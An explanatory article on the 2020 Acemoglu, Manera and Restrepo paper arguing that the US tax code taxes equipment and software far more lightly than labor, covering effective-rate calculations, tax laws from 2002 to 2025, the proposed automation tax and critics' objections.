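# Acemoglu and Restrepo on US Tax Bias Toward Automation

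## How US taxes on machines fell below taxes on labor, 1980 to 2018

Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo make the fullest case that the US tax code favors automation in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), published in *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*. They argue that government takes a much larger share of the value of work than of the return on equipment and software, so firms give tasks to machines even where the machines save them little. They estimate that taxes in the 2010s took about 25.5 percent of the value of work and about 10 percent of the return on equipment and software, and that the second figure fell to about 5 percent after the 2017 tax law.

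### Tasks and so-so automation

The paper relies on a task-based model, in which output comes from many tasks, each done by either capital (machines and software) or labor. Automation moves a task from labor to capital.

Suppose a maker of metal parts employs an inspector at a total cost of $60,000 a year, and a camera system could do the same inspection. If the tax system treated the two alike, the camera would cost $61,000 a year and the firm would keep the inspector. A tax break on equipment lowers the camera's cost to $59,000, so the firm buys it. The firm saves $1,000 a year and the inspector loses the job, which economists call displacement. The economy as a whole now spends slightly more on inspection, because the tax break changes who pays for the camera but doesn't reduce the labor and materials needed to build it.

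If the camera had cost $20,000, the firm would have bought it under almost any tax rule. It could also have used the $40,000 a year it saved to cut prices or expand, which raises demand for workers in the tasks that people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo had earlier coined the term "so-so automation" for machines that displace workers but raise productivity only slightly. Taxes mainly affect this kind of automation. A tax break changes a firm's decision only when the machine would otherwise have cost more than the worker, so the automation it causes can never save the firm more than the amount of the break.

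In the model, automation of either kind lowers the labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. In US private business outside farming, the labor share fell from 63 percent in 1980 to 56 percent in 2017. Over those years the median real wage grew by 16 percent while output per head doubled, and the real wage of men with a high school diploma fell by 6 percent. Manufacturers had 2.5 industrial robots per thousand workers in 1993 and 20 by 2019. Acemoglu and colleagues begin from these figures, which make automation a plausible cause of the decline in the labor share. The figures do not establish that the tax code contributed, since Congress made its largest changes to the tax treatment of equipment after 2000, some twenty years into the period.

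### Measuring the tax on a machine

The US tax on a machine combines several taxes and deductions rather than a single statutory rate. A firm that buys a machine may owe corporate income tax on what the machine earns, the firm's shareholders owe tax on dividends and capital gains, its lenders owe tax on interest, and deductions offset part of the bill. The effective tax rate is the share of an investment's return that the whole tax system takes. Acemoglu and colleagues compute it from two returns. The first is the return, before tax but after depreciation, that the machine must earn for the firm to be willing to buy it. The second is the return that investors keep after all taxes. If the machine must earn 5 percent and investors keep 4 percent, the effective rate is 20 percent.

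To find the return that the machine has to earn, the paper follows a method that Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson published in 1967, which works out what the last dollar of investment must bring in for the firm to break even. Take a C corporation, the kind of company that pays corporate income tax, and let it raise the dollar by selling shares. Each year the machine must earn, before tax,

(1 − ατc)/(1 − τc) × (r + δ)

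Here τc is the corporate tax rate and r is the return shareholders require before their own taxes. Total depreciation, δ, is the fraction of its value that the machine loses in a year through wear and falling prices. The symbol α is the present value of the deductions the firm can take for each dollar it invests.

Without taxes the machine would have to earn r + δ, enough to pay the shareholders and replace what wears out. Dividing by 1 − τc raises the bar, because the firm keeps only that part of each dollar it earns. Multiplying by 1 − ατc lowers it again, because the deductions in effect refund part of the purchase price. Subtracting δ from the result gives the required net return. Shareholders, whose own tax rate is τe, keep r(1 − τe), and so

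effective rate = 1 − r(1 − τe)/(required earnings − δ)

Most of the history below concerns changes in α, the present value of the depreciation deductions on each dollar invested. A firm ordinarily deducts the cost of a machine over several years, on a schedule that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sets by type of asset. The part it may deduct from taxable income each year is called a depreciation allowance. In the appendix to the working-paper version, Acemoglu and colleagues matched each asset type to an IRS schedule. They list a tax life of five years for computers, seven for metalworking machinery and 39 for most commercial buildings. For a machine with a ten-year life, the schedule allows 10 percent of the cost in the first year, 18 percent in the second and 14.4 percent in the third, and levels off at about 6.5 percent. Later deductions are worth less than early ones, so the allowances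 are discounted at 4.36 percent a year. Their total value is then about 86 cents per dollar invested, which makes α 0.86.

Bonus depreciation lets the firm deduct a set share of the cost in the first year and the rest on the ordinary schedule. A 50 percent bonus therefore raises α from 0.86 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.86, or 0.93. With a 100 percent bonus, called full expensing, α is 1.

The table below is an illustration that uses the paper's inputs, but it is not a result from the paper. The corporate rate is 26.4 percent and the shareholder tax is 11.8 percent, both for 2011, and the return to shareholders is 4.36 percent. Total depreciation is about 14.8 percent, made up of 13.9 percent yearly wear and a 1 percent yearly fall in equipment prices. The last column is for a machine financed with bonds, and uses a bond return of 4.21 percent and a bondholder tax of 16.84 percent.

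| Rule for a machine with a ten-year tax life | α | Effective rate, shares | Effective rate, bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary schedule | 0.86 | 28% | 12% |
| 30 percent bonus | 0.90 | 24% | 6% |
| 50 percent bonus | 0.93 | 21% | 1% |
| Full expensing | 1.00 | 12% | −13% |

Small changes in α have a large effect on the effective tax rate. Raising α from 0.9 to 1 lowers the required earnings only from 19.8 to 19.1 cents a year per dollar invested, but nearly 15 of those cents replace the machine's lost value. The effective rate is calculated on the remainder, which falls from 5.0 cents to 4.4, while shareholders keep 3.8 cents in both cases. With full expensing (α = 1), the corporate tax cancels out completely because the government refunds the same fraction of the cost that it later takes from the earnings. Only the shareholders' own tax of 11.8 percent remains. If allowances matched the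 machine's true loss of value, α would be about 0.77 and the effective rate about 35 percent. The ordinary US schedule was already more generous than that before any bonus depreciation.

Bond finance lowers the tax further because the firm can also deduct the interest it pays. The term r + δ in the formula becomes b(1 − τc) + δ, where b is the return on the bond. With full expensing, the machine then needs to earn a net return of only 3.1 percent, while the bondholder keeps 3.5 percent after tax. The Treasury makes up the difference, so the tax rate is −13 percent, which is a subsidy. The subsidy arises because the company deducts interest at 26.4 percent while the bondholder pays only 16.84 percent tax on it. The bondholder's rate is low mainly because funds and accounts that owe no further tax hold about a third of corporate bonds.

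Many US businesses are pass-throughs, such as partnerships, whose profits are taxed as their owners' personal income and are not subject to the corporate tax. For these businesses, full expensing brings the effective rate to zero on a machine that the owners buy with their own money. Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the rate for each type of asset, form of business and source of finance, then averaged the results to get the 10 percent figure for the 2010s. With share finance alone, the figure would be 12 percent, according to a robustness check in their appendix, so the subsidy to borrowing accounts for little of the result.

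Several inputs are judgment calls. For the corporate rate, the paper uses the tax that C corporations actually paid, divided by their profits after depreciation allowances, instead of the statutory rate. Its 2011 averages are 26.4 percent for C corporations and 14.6 percent for partnerships and sole proprietors, close to the 23 and 14.7 percent that Michael Cooper and colleagues calculated from IRS data in 2016. The paper holds interest rates at long-run averages and assumes that firms expect each year's tax rules to last forever. It also assumes that new shares fund new investment, which pushes the estimates up. Firms pay for much of their investment out of retained profits, on which the tax may be lower.

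### Measuring the tax on labor

For labor, the comparison is between what a worker costs the firm and what the job is worth to the worker after tax. The gap has three sources. The first is personal income tax, which averages close to 10 percent for people below the 95th percentile of earners. The second is the payroll tax on wages that funds Social Security and Medicare, which totals 15.3 percent, split between employer and employee. The third is that employers pay part of compensation as health insurance and pension contributions, which studies find workers value at an average of 65 cents per dollar.

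Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a worker costs $100, with $90 in salary and $10 in benefits. The two taxes take $22.77 of the salary and the benefits lose $3.50 of their value, for an effective tax rate of a little over 26 percent. Using actual compensation data, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated about 25.5 percent. The benefits discount is an unusual tax because the missing 35 cents on the dollar never reach the Treasury. Without it, the rate in this example would still be near 23 percent, more than twice the rate on equipment.

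The full payroll tax applies only to earnings below a yearly ceiling, near the 95th percentile of income. The paper uses the full rate on the grounds that the jobs most open to automation are in the middle of the income distribution. Using averages over all earners instead, about 10 percent for the payroll tax and 14.6 percent for income tax, gives nearly the same total.

The higher estimate, 33.5 percent, includes the public benefits people lose when they find work, such as unemployment insurance, disability payments and income-tested transfers. To the worker, that loss is like a tax on taking the job. Benjamin Austin, Edward Glaeser and Lawrence Summers had estimated that each person out of work cost the public about $4,900 a year between 2010 and 2016. That is about 8 percent of average yearly compensation, which brings the rate from 25.5 to 33.5 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues kept 25.5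 percent as their baseline.

To check their estimated tax rates, they applied 25.5 percent to all labor income and 10 percent to all net capital income. This gave revenue of 18.6 percent of GDP, close to the actual average of 18.7 percent for the same taxes from 1981 to 2018. The match supports the labor rate but is a weak test of the capital rate, because net capital income is much smaller than labor income.

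### The tax laws of 2002 to 2017

The average tax rate that C corporations paid on their profits rose from 25 percent in 1981 to 35 percent in 2000, even though the statutory rate fell from 46 to 35 percent. In 2000 the effective rate on equipment and software was about 20 percent, already below the rate on labor but only by about five points. Eric Zwick, an economist whose comment appears alongside the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, argues that the investment tax credit and fast write-offs of 1981 to 1986 were more generous to capital than the bonus depreciation of recent years. If he is right, the low rates of the 2010s were partly a return to earlier tax treatment.

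Congress introduced bonus depreciation to counter a recession. The Job Creation and Worker Assistance Act of 2002 let firms immediately deduct 30 percent of the cost of new equipment for 2002 and 2003. In 2003, the Jobs and Growth Tax Relief Reconciliation Act raised the share to 50 percent for 2004, after which the bonus lapsed. The Economic Stimulus Act of 2008 restored it at 50 percent, and later laws extended it until 2017. One of these, the Tax Relief, Unemployment Insurance Reauthorization, and Job Creation Act of December 2010, allowed full expensing, or immediate deduction of the entire cost, for purchases between September 2010 and the end of 2011. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 provided full expensing for 2018 through 2022 and cut the statutory corporate rate to 21 percent. Presidents of both parties signed these laws. The bonus covered most assets with a tax life below twenty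 years, which includes nearly all equipment and software but excludes most buildings.

The effective tax rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. The rate on labor hardly changed, so the gap between them grew from about five percentage points to fifteen and then twenty. Buildings once had a lower effective rate than equipment and software, but by the end of the period they had a higher one.

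Acemoglu and colleagues recomputed the tax rates with allowances treated as they were in 2000, to measure how much of the decline came from depreciation rules. About half of the decline disappeared. The rest must come from other inputs that changed. The largest change was in the average tax on C corporations, which fell from 35 percent in 2000 to 17.5 percent in 2018. Profits also moved out of the corporate tax, as C corporations' share of corporate profits fell from 93 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2018.

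The effects of full expensing and a lower corporate rate do not add up. Once a firm can expense the whole cost of a machine, a lower corporate rate does not reduce the tax on a machine financed by shareholders, because the corporate tax has already canceled out, and it shrinks the subsidy for one financed by bondholders. With the 2018 average rate of 17.5 percent in place of 26.4 percent, the −13 percent in the table becomes about −1 percent. The drop to 5 percent for C corporations after 2017 therefore owes much more to full expensing than to the better-known cut in the corporate rate. The value of expensing was later disputed, since it brings deductions forward without adding to their total.

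Other sources give slightly different numbers. Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), a summary of the draft that the three economists presented that March, puts labor taxes above 28.5 percent, a figure they revised before publication. MIT Sloan's account of a brief they wrote for an MIT task force on the future of work gives average rates for the 2000s and 2010s of 25 percent on labor and 5 percent on capital, including buildings. In the published paper, the 5 percent rate applies only to equipment and software, and only from 2018.

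### Why the Congressional Budget Office had higher figures

The Congressional Budget Office's *Taxing Capital Income* (2014) put the effective tax rate on all capital income at 18 percent, with rates ranging from 29 percent for businesses to almost nothing for owner-occupied housing. The business rate is nearly three times the 10 percent in the 2020 paper.

Part of the difference arises because the 29 percent figure is an average over business investment in general, while the 10 percent figure is for equipment and software. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the rest to two choices by the budget office. Most importantly, it left out bonus depreciation because Congress might not extend it. It also used the statutory corporate rate, then 35 percent, while Acemoglu and colleagues used the lower average rate that companies paid. In the example above, the machine that shareholders pay for is taxed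 at 21 percent with a 50 percent bonus and a corporate rate of 26.4 percent, but at 34 percent with no bonus and a corporate rate of 35 percent.

Congress extended the bonus year after year and then doubled it, which supports the later paper's treatment of it. Which corporate tax rate to use is harder to settle. Companies pay less than the statutory rate on average because of credits, past losses and other reliefs, but some of these do not grow when a firm buys one more machine. A profitable company with no reliefs left to use would owe the full 35 percent on the machine's earnings, so the budget office's rate is the better guide for that company. Acemoglu and his coauthors treat the average as a blend of the different rates that firms face at the margin. This is a reasonable assumption for the economy as a whole, but it is not a measurement.

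## The 2020 paper: optimal taxes and the automation tax

Acemoglu and colleagues used optimal taxes, the rates on capital and labor that raise a fixed revenue with the least loss of welfare, as their standard for judging whether the tax system is biased. They needed a standard because a gap between the two tax rates does not by itself mean that firms automate too much. Governments often have good reasons to tax different things at different rates, and one influential line of theory concludes that they should not tax capital at all in the long run.

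### Sorting tasks between machines and workers

Acemoglu and colleagues number the tasks in their model from 0 to 1 in order of labor's comparative advantage, so people are more productive relative to machines in higher-numbered tasks. For each task, firms rent machines or hire workers, whichever is cheaper. Capital therefore does the tasks below a threshold, θ, and labor does those above it. Automation is a rise in θ. At the threshold, machines and workers cost the same, so firms save nothing by automating the last task, which makes it the purest case of so-so automation.

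Cheaper capital affects workers in two ways. It leads firms to use more machinery in tasks they have already automated, which helps workers because tasks are complements. A firm that produces more welded parts, for example, needs more people to inspect them. Cheaper capital also leads firms to automate more tasks, which raises θ and displaces workers. Acemoglu and colleagues set the balance between these effects to match a 2014 study by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, which implies that a 10 percent fall in the cost of using capital eventually lowers the labor share by 0.83 to 1.67 percentage points.

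The model also contains a labor wedge, a gap between the wage and what a worker gives up by working. It can arise because workers bargain for higher pay or because firms pay extra to secure effort. Firms hire fewer people at the higher wage, so employment is too low even without taxes, and a tax on labor lowers it further. With a wedge of 15 percent and a tax of 25.5 percent, an hour of work that produces $100 takes time the worker values at 0.85 × 0.745 × $100, or about $63. One more hour would therefore leave society about $37 better off. The corresponding gap for capital is much smaller, since at a tax rate of 10 percent a saver keeps $90 of a $100 net return on an investment.

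### The optimal tax formulas

The government in the model has to raise a fixed amount from its taxes on capital and labor. The best rates satisfy

τk/(1 − τk) = m/εk

τl/(1 − τl) = m/εl − (1 − m)w

Here τk and τl are the effective tax rates on capital and labor, and w is the labor wedge. The supply elasticities, εk and εl, measure the percentage rise in the supply of capital or labor when the share of its income left after tax rises by one percent. The number m lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the government's need for revenue.

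Dividing by the elasticity means the government should tax capital or labor more lightly if people would withdraw it more readily. The last term lowers the tax on labor further, to offset part of the employment shortfall that the wedge causes. If the two elasticities were equal and there were no wedge, the best rates on capital and labor would be the same.

For the elasticities, Acemoglu and colleagues use 0.65 for capital, based mainly on studies of wealth tax reforms in Europe, and 0.7 for labor. They set the wedge at 0.15, the middle of the range of estimates for how much workers permanently lose in earnings when they lose a job. Other economists dispute these choices, especially the elasticity of capital. With them, m comes to about 0.2362, and the formulas give

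capital: 0.2362/0.65 = 0.3634, so τk = 0.3634/1.3634 = 26.65 percent

labor: 0.2362/0.7 − 0.7638 × 0.15 = 0.2228, so τl = 0.2228/1.2228 = 18.22 percent

The actual tax rates in the 2010s were 10 percent on equipment and software and 25.5 percent on labor. In the model, the optimal rate is higher on capital than on labor. Most of the difference between the two optimal rates comes from the wedge. Without the wedge, and with the same m, the optimal labor rate would be 25.2 percent.

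Rearranging the formulas gives the welfare loss, beyond the dollar itself, from raising one more dollar through each tax. At the rates of the 2010s, this loss was about 45 cents for the labor tax and 8 cents for the capital tax. The paper calls the US system biased against labor because of this gap. At the optimal rates, the loss is about 31 cents for both, so shifting the burden from one tax to the other would bring no further gain.

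The formulas assume that the government balances its budget in every period. The theory behind a zero tax on capital instead allows the government to build up assets and fund its spending with the income from them. It also usually assumes that the supply of capital is infinitely elastic in the long run.

### Why automation can be excessive

When taxes are optimal, the government has no reason to interfere with automation. Taxes determine how much people work and save. Firms then divide tasks between capital and labor in the cheapest way, which also gets the most output from the capital and labor available. Forcing firms to give a task back to workers would reduce that output. It might draw more people into work, but if more employment were worth the lost output, the government would already have cut the labor tax to get it. The result follows a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees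 published in 1971. In an interview with Brookings, Acemoglu described the appeal of fixing the tax system as "leaving automation decisions in the private sector".

When taxes are biased against labor, a small cut in automation helps. Suppose the government makes firms return the last automated task to workers. This reduces output very little, because the machine was hardly cheaper than the worker. Demand for labor rises, more people work, and each additional $100 of output from their work brings society the $37 gain described above. Demand for capital falls, but the resulting loss is smaller because the tax on capital is low.

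Economists call the lost output second-order and the gain in employment first-order. If machines save $100 a year in one automated task, $200 in another and so on up to $1,000 in a tenth, returning the first task to workers costs $100 a year and returning all ten costs $5,500. The cost rises 55-fold, while the benefit from employment rises only about tenfold. A small reduction in automation therefore costs almost nothing, but each further task costs more to return. The best policy returns tasks to workers up to the one where the lost savings equal the benefit from employment.

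This argument requires that firms have automated up to the point where machines stop being cheaper than workers. If available technology sets the limit instead, machines may still save a great deal on the last task firms can automate. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their result would fail if those savings were large enough.

### The automation tax

The paper proposes an automation tax to reduce automation without making all machines more expensive. It is added to the ordinary capital tax only for capital used in tasks above a chosen threshold, where people still have a comparative advantage. With other taxes unchanged, the best rate is 10.15 percent, and firms then automate a task only if doing so lowers its cost by more than that. The metal-parts maker with a $60,000 inspector would buy the camera system only if it cost less than about $53,900 a year. In the model,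 nobody pays the automation tax because firms leave the taxed tasks to workers.

If the government can cut the labor tax as far as it likes, the best policy includes a higher tax on all capital. But a higher tax on all capital would discourage both the camera that replaces the inspector and better welding robots in a factory where robots already do the welding. Fewer welded parts would mean less work for inspectors. If politics or budget needs keep the labor tax above its best level, the best available policy may therefore be to cut the general tax on capital, or even subsidize capital, while taxing automation at the margin, so that the factory gets better robots and keeps its inspectors.

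A tax on all robots would therefore be a poor substitute, because it would also fall on the welding robots. Acemoglu and colleagues also doubt that a wealth tax would work, because it falls on rich owners and does not necessarily raise the tax on using a machine. They consider higher corporate taxes and smaller depreciation allowances more direct ways to tax capital.

### What the simulations show

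The table gives the paper's results for four policies, each compared with the tax system of the 2010s, under which the labor share is 56 percent.

| Policy | Capital tax | Labor tax | Automation tax | Employment | Labor share | Net output | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal taxes | 26.65% | 18.22% | none | +4.02% | +0.78 points | +0.44% | +0.38% |
| Automation tax alone | 10% | 25.5% | 10.15% | +1.14% | +1.93 points | −0.10% | +0.09% |
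| Automation tax and lower capital tax | 8.39% | 25.5% | 12.90% | +1.59% | +2.44 points | +0.16% | +0.14% |
| Automation tax and lower labor tax | 10% | 24.89% | 13.07% | +1.96% | +2.54 points | +0.20% | +0.18% |

Optimal taxes raise welfare by the equivalent of a 0.38 percent increase in consumption. This gain is much smaller than the rise in employment because people who work more give up time they value. Optimal taxes also lower θ from 0.276 to 0.265, so automation displaces 3.3 percent fewer workers. With the higher estimate of the labor tax, 33.5 percent, the gains grow to 6.07 percent in employment and 0.81 percent in welfare. In the March 2020 conference draft, Acemoglu and colleagues had estimated an employment gain of 5.85 percent and a 0.53-point rise in the labor share, but they replaced these figures in the published version.

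The automation tax raises the labor share more than optimal taxes do, although it adds fewer jobs. Optimal taxes make capital more expensive in every task, including those machines will keep doing. Firms cannot easily do without these tasks, so they spend more of their budget on them, and a smaller share of total income goes to workers. The labor share is therefore an unreliable guide to which policy is best for welfare.

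The paper also uses the model to compare the tax cuts described earlier with a cut in labor taxes. In the model, lowering the tax rate on equipment and software from 20 to 10 percent, as happened between 2000 and the mid-2010s, raises employment by 1.01 percent and costs the government $162,851 in revenue per job. A labor tax cut with the same total cost, from 25.5 to 21.09 percent, raises employment by 3.56 percent at $45,954 per job. It also raises net output by 2.83 percent, compared with 2.38 percent for the cut on equipment and software.

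Combining a capital tax of 8.58 percent with an automation tax of 11.42 percent costs $67,316 per job, and moving fully to the optimal rates costs $32,378 per job. The 2017 law does slightly worse than the earlier cuts, and together they cost $169,857 per job.

Capital tax cuts are an expensive way to create jobs in the model, partly because they increase automation, which offsets some of the new demand for workers. A labor tax cut slightly reduces automation. These costs per job are outputs of the model, not observed in employment records. Their ranking follows from the same elasticities and wedge that produce the optimal rates, so it is not separate evidence that the tax system is biased.

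### Training, research and rents

In one extension of the model, workers can invest in skills, which strengthens the case for a lower tax on labor. A tax on wages reduces the reward for training as well as for working, so the total supply of skilled work responds more strongly to taxes. The elasticity of this supply rises from 0.7 to 0.86, which changes the optimal rates to 16.90 percent on labor and 29.21 percent on capital. Moving to those rates raises employment by 5.73 percent and welfare by 0.59 percent.

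The other extension, on the direction of innovation, leaves the optimal tax formulas unchanged but gives the government a reason to steer research as well. Technology developers choose between research that automates existing tasks and research that creates new tasks for people or makes them more productive. The further developers depart from the past direction of research, the more it costs them. They also collect only part of the value of what they invent, so they change course less than would be best for society. If past taxes pushed research too far toward automation, correcting the taxes would not bring it back far enough. The government might also have to subsidize research into new tasks and temporarily discourage further research into automation.

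Acemoglu and other coauthors reached a similar conclusion about climate policy in 2012. They found that where polluting technology is more advanced than clean technology, clean research needs subsidies as well as a carbon tax. The case for steering automation research is less well supported, because the 2020 paper does not measure how far taxes shifted research or estimate how large the subsidies should be.

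Both extensions keep the assumption that the labor wedge is the same in every task. If it varies, firms can automate too much even when taxes are optimal. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) study this case in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*. Some jobs pay rents, which are wages above what the worker could earn elsewhere, and firms have the strongest incentive to automate those jobs. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour under a union contract and could produce $20 an hour in another job. A firm that replaces the worker with a machine costing $25 an hour saves $5 an hour, but it uses $25 of resources to free up labor worth $20.

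Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate from US data for 1980 to 2016 that this kind of loss offset 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation. Their estimate does not depend on the tax code. It adds to the case for limiting some automation directly and suggests that much of the excess automation would remain after a tax reform.

### Could a government collect the tax?

The automation tax requires the government to know which tasks people can still do almost as cheaply as machines. Lawrence Katz, a labor economist who commented on the paper at Brookings, doubts that tax authorities could find this out. The tax code treats buildings, equipment and software differently and groups assets by how long they last, but none of these categories shows how an asset affects workers. One software package may help an employee work faster, while another in the same category replaces her. A March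 2020 post on the economics blog Conversable Economist made a similar point, noting that the two kinds of automation are easy to separate in a model, where each can have its own variable.

Even with full information about a firm, officials might misjudge a technology. Katz's example is self-driving long-haul trucks, which could displace many drivers for a small saving and so look like an obvious target for the tax. But the trucks might also lead to new roads and much cheaper transport, open markets for goods that now sell only locally, and create jobs in short-haul trucking and logistics. He considers tying a firm's capital taxes to whether it keeps its workers, but too many other things affect hiring for that to work well. He prefers wage subsidies and training for the workers most at risk.

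Firms would also try to avoid the tax. Zwick (2020), in *Comments on "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?"*, gives the example of bonus depreciation, a much simpler rule. Consultants began to offer "cost segregation", relabeling parts of a new building, such as fixed interior features, as shorter-lived assets that qualify for the bonus. The business grew large enough to have its own professional society and code of ethics. An automation tax would give firms a similar reason to describe a machine that replaces workers as one that assists them, and Zwick expects it to create plenty of work for accountants.

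*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) recommends a tax on each task a firm automates, but for a different reason: when a firm replaces its workers, they have less to spend at other firms. The paper notes that the government would have to observe how much each firm automates, and suggests that records of AI purchases may make this easier. Such records could show that a company bought a system for handling customer calls, but not how much cheaper the system was than the staff, which the 2020 tax depends on.

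In the discussion at Brookings, Acemoglu agreed that the practicality of an automation tax needed more thought. He said that optimal taxes would make the tax unnecessary, and that if it proved impractical, the government could still improve welfare by reducing the subsidy to capital and cutting payroll taxes. In an October 2020 interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he recommended returning to the tax structure of the 1990s and did not mention an automation tax. He also wanted lower payroll taxes but thought them less likely because of the budget deficit. The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), a summary of a later paper he wrote with David Autor and Simon Johnson, likewise recommends bringing the tax rates on workers and machines closer together.

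In the model, this fallback creates jobs because of the payroll tax cut. Raising the tax rate on equipment and software from 10 back to 20 percent, with no other change, would lower employment by about 1 percent. Using the revenue to cut the labor tax to 21.09 percent would instead leave employment about 2.5 percent higher than under the system of the 2010s. If Congress will not cut payroll taxes, the country is in the situation that Acemoglu and his coauthors designed the automation tax for.

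## Disputes over the estimates, 2020 to 2026

Much of the criticism of the 2020 paper concerns three inputs to its model: the tax rate on capital, the elasticity of capital supply, and the size of market failures outside the tax system. Critics also ask whether firms used the tax cuts to replace workers.

### Timing, wages and the payroll tax

Expensing lets a firm deduct the cost of a machine sooner, but the total deduction stays the same. Zwick argues that the 10 percent estimate does not fully account for this, because tax receipts fall in the years when firms claim the bonus and rise later, when firms have fewer deductions left. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (2026), Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes the low figure largely to this error.

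The formula does account for the timing of the deductions themselves. For the ten-year machine described earlier, the deductions on each $100 of spending are worth $86 today on the ordinary schedule and $100 under expensing. At a corporate tax rate of 26.4 percent, getting the deductions early saves the firm about $3.70.

The weaker input is the corporate rate, which Acemoglu and colleagues estimate from the taxes companies paid in a given year. Suppose a company earns $200, deducts a $100 machine at once and pays 35 percent tax on the rest, or $35. Dividing the tax by $200 gives a misleading rate of 17.5 percent instead of the true 35 percent, which comes from dividing by the $100 left after the deduction. Zwick describes the paper's denominator as profit before deductions. In the published version, it is profit after depreciation allowances, which avoids this error if those allowances match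 what firms claimed on their tax returns.

Even a large error in the corporate tax rate would change little. With 50 percent bonus depreciation, raising the corporate rate from 26.4 to 35 percent increases the effective tax rate on a machine from 21 to 24 percent if it is financed with equity, and lowers it from 1 to −3 percent if it is financed with debt. At the paper's elasticities, the tax on capital would have to reach about 32 percent to eliminate the bias against labor.

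Zwick's other point about timing is a stronger objection, though to a different claim. When interest rates are low, firms lose little by waiting for their deductions. At the paper's interest rate of 4.36 percent, moving from the ordinary schedule to full expensing cuts the yearly cost of using a machine by about 5 percent, compared with about 2.5 percent at an interest rate of 2 percent. A firm deciding whether to replace a worker considers this whole cost, most of which is depreciation, so the fall in the effective tax rate from 28 to 12 percent overstates the change in incentives. Zwick concludes that bonus depreciation could have had much effect on automation nationally only if firms can very easily substitute machines for workers.

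The paper's own simulation supports him on this. In the model, the capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s lower the labor share from 56.3 to 56 percent, whereas the actual share fell by seven points between 1980 and 2017. The tax system can be biased against labor without having caused much of that decline.

In the slides for his Brookings talk, *Discussion of "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?"*, Zwick (2020) also noted that the estimates for the early 1980s appear to omit the investment tax credit, so they may exaggerate how far capital taxes later fell. But companies could already immediately deduct the cost of writing their own software, so the tax rate on software may have been even lower than the paper's figure. He thinks the paper's costs per job are too high, because the government recovers part of the lost revenue in later years.

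Michel argues that expensing does not favor capital, because firms deduct wages in the year they pay them and expensing treats machines the same way. Garrett Watson of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that supports full expensing, makes the same argument. This is nearly right for the corporate tax. Under full expensing, the tax cancels out for a machine that shareholders pay for, and only the deduction for interest still favors capital. But the 25.5 percent rate on labor consists largely of income and payroll taxes, which expensing does not change.

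Michel replies that workers bear the payroll tax through lower pay, so it does not make hiring more expensive. An inspector who would cost the firm $60,000 without the tax still costs $60,000 with it, and she takes home less. This holds only if people work just as much for less money, but Michel accepts that the tax changes workers' behavior. If some workers cut their hours or leave work, employers have to pay more to fill the jobs and so bear part of the tax.

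In the model, the harm from a labor tax depends on how much work people give up, regardless of who formally pays the tax. The payroll objection therefore amounts to a claim that the supply elasticity of labor is well below the paper's 0.7. At an elasticity of 0.3, the welfare loss from raising one more dollar through the labor tax falls from 45 cents to 16 cents. That is still twice the 8 cents for capital, and the two would be equal only if the elasticity fell to about 0.15.

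Michel also cites very different tax rates: a Treasury average of 17 percent for federal taxes on labor, and estimates by the economist Kyle Pomerleau that mostly put average rates on investment between the mid-20s and the mid-30s. These rates would overturn the result, because with labor taxed at 17 percent, the bias disappears once the rate on capital reaches about 26 percent. But average rates include the tax on profits far above what investors require, while the decision to buy one more machine depends on the tax on an investment that earns just the return they require.

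Watson also draws this distinction in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, and says that full expensing reduces the tax on such an investment to zero, which is lower than the 2020 estimate. He and Michel defend the low rate. Michel regards a tax on the ordinary return to saving as a second tax on wages that people have saved, and both would tax only returns above the ordinary one. Their deeper disagreement with Acemoglu and colleagues is therefore about whether the government should tax ordinary returns.

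### The 2025 tax law

Full expensing under the 2017 law ended after 2022, and the bonus fell to 80 percent in 2023 and 60 percent in 2024. At the 2018 average corporate rate of 17.5 percent, this raised the effective rate on the ten-year machine from 12 to 16 percent under share finance. In July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act permanently restored the 100 percent bonus for equipment acquired after January 19, 2025. According to Michel, firms can also immediately deduct research spending and the cost of factory buildings, but must still write off most other commercial buildings over three to four decades.

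MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (October 2026) gives 5 percent as the current tax rate on equipment and software, but that figure is the 2020 paper's estimate for 2018. Bonus depreciation is back at its 2018 level, so the true rate may well be close to 5 percent, but an up-to-date estimate would need current data on corporate taxes, interest rates and sources of finance. The new law also weakens one of Zwick's objections by making the bonus permanent. A temporary bonus mostly shifts purchases and tax receipts from one year to another, whereas a permanent one lowers the tax on every future machine.

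### How elastic is the supply of capital?

A more serious challenge to the result concerns the elasticity of capital supply, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at 0.65. A higher value would lower the best tax rate on capital. Robert Hall, whose 1967 method the paper uses to measure capital taxes, called any value below one extremely low. He argued that wealthy people supply most of the capital, so the saving of a typical household is a poor guide to it. Katz added that capital moves easily between countries.

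Zwick questioned whether studies of wealth taxes on small groups can reveal the elasticity for a whole economy. He pointed instead to estimates of 6 to 14 by Christopher House and Matthew Shapiro, based on the first round of bonus depreciation.

Acemoglu replied that the supply of capital may be very elastic for individual firms but much less so for the economy as a whole. A single manufacturer can fund new machines by offering investors slightly more than other firms do. All US firms together can get more capital only if people save more or foreigners invest more. The House and Shapiro estimates also come from a temporary tax break, which gives firms a reason to buy this year instead of next. In the model, an elasticity above 9 would mean the government could raise more revenue by cutting a 10 percent capital tax, so the top of their range is hard to accept as a long-run value.

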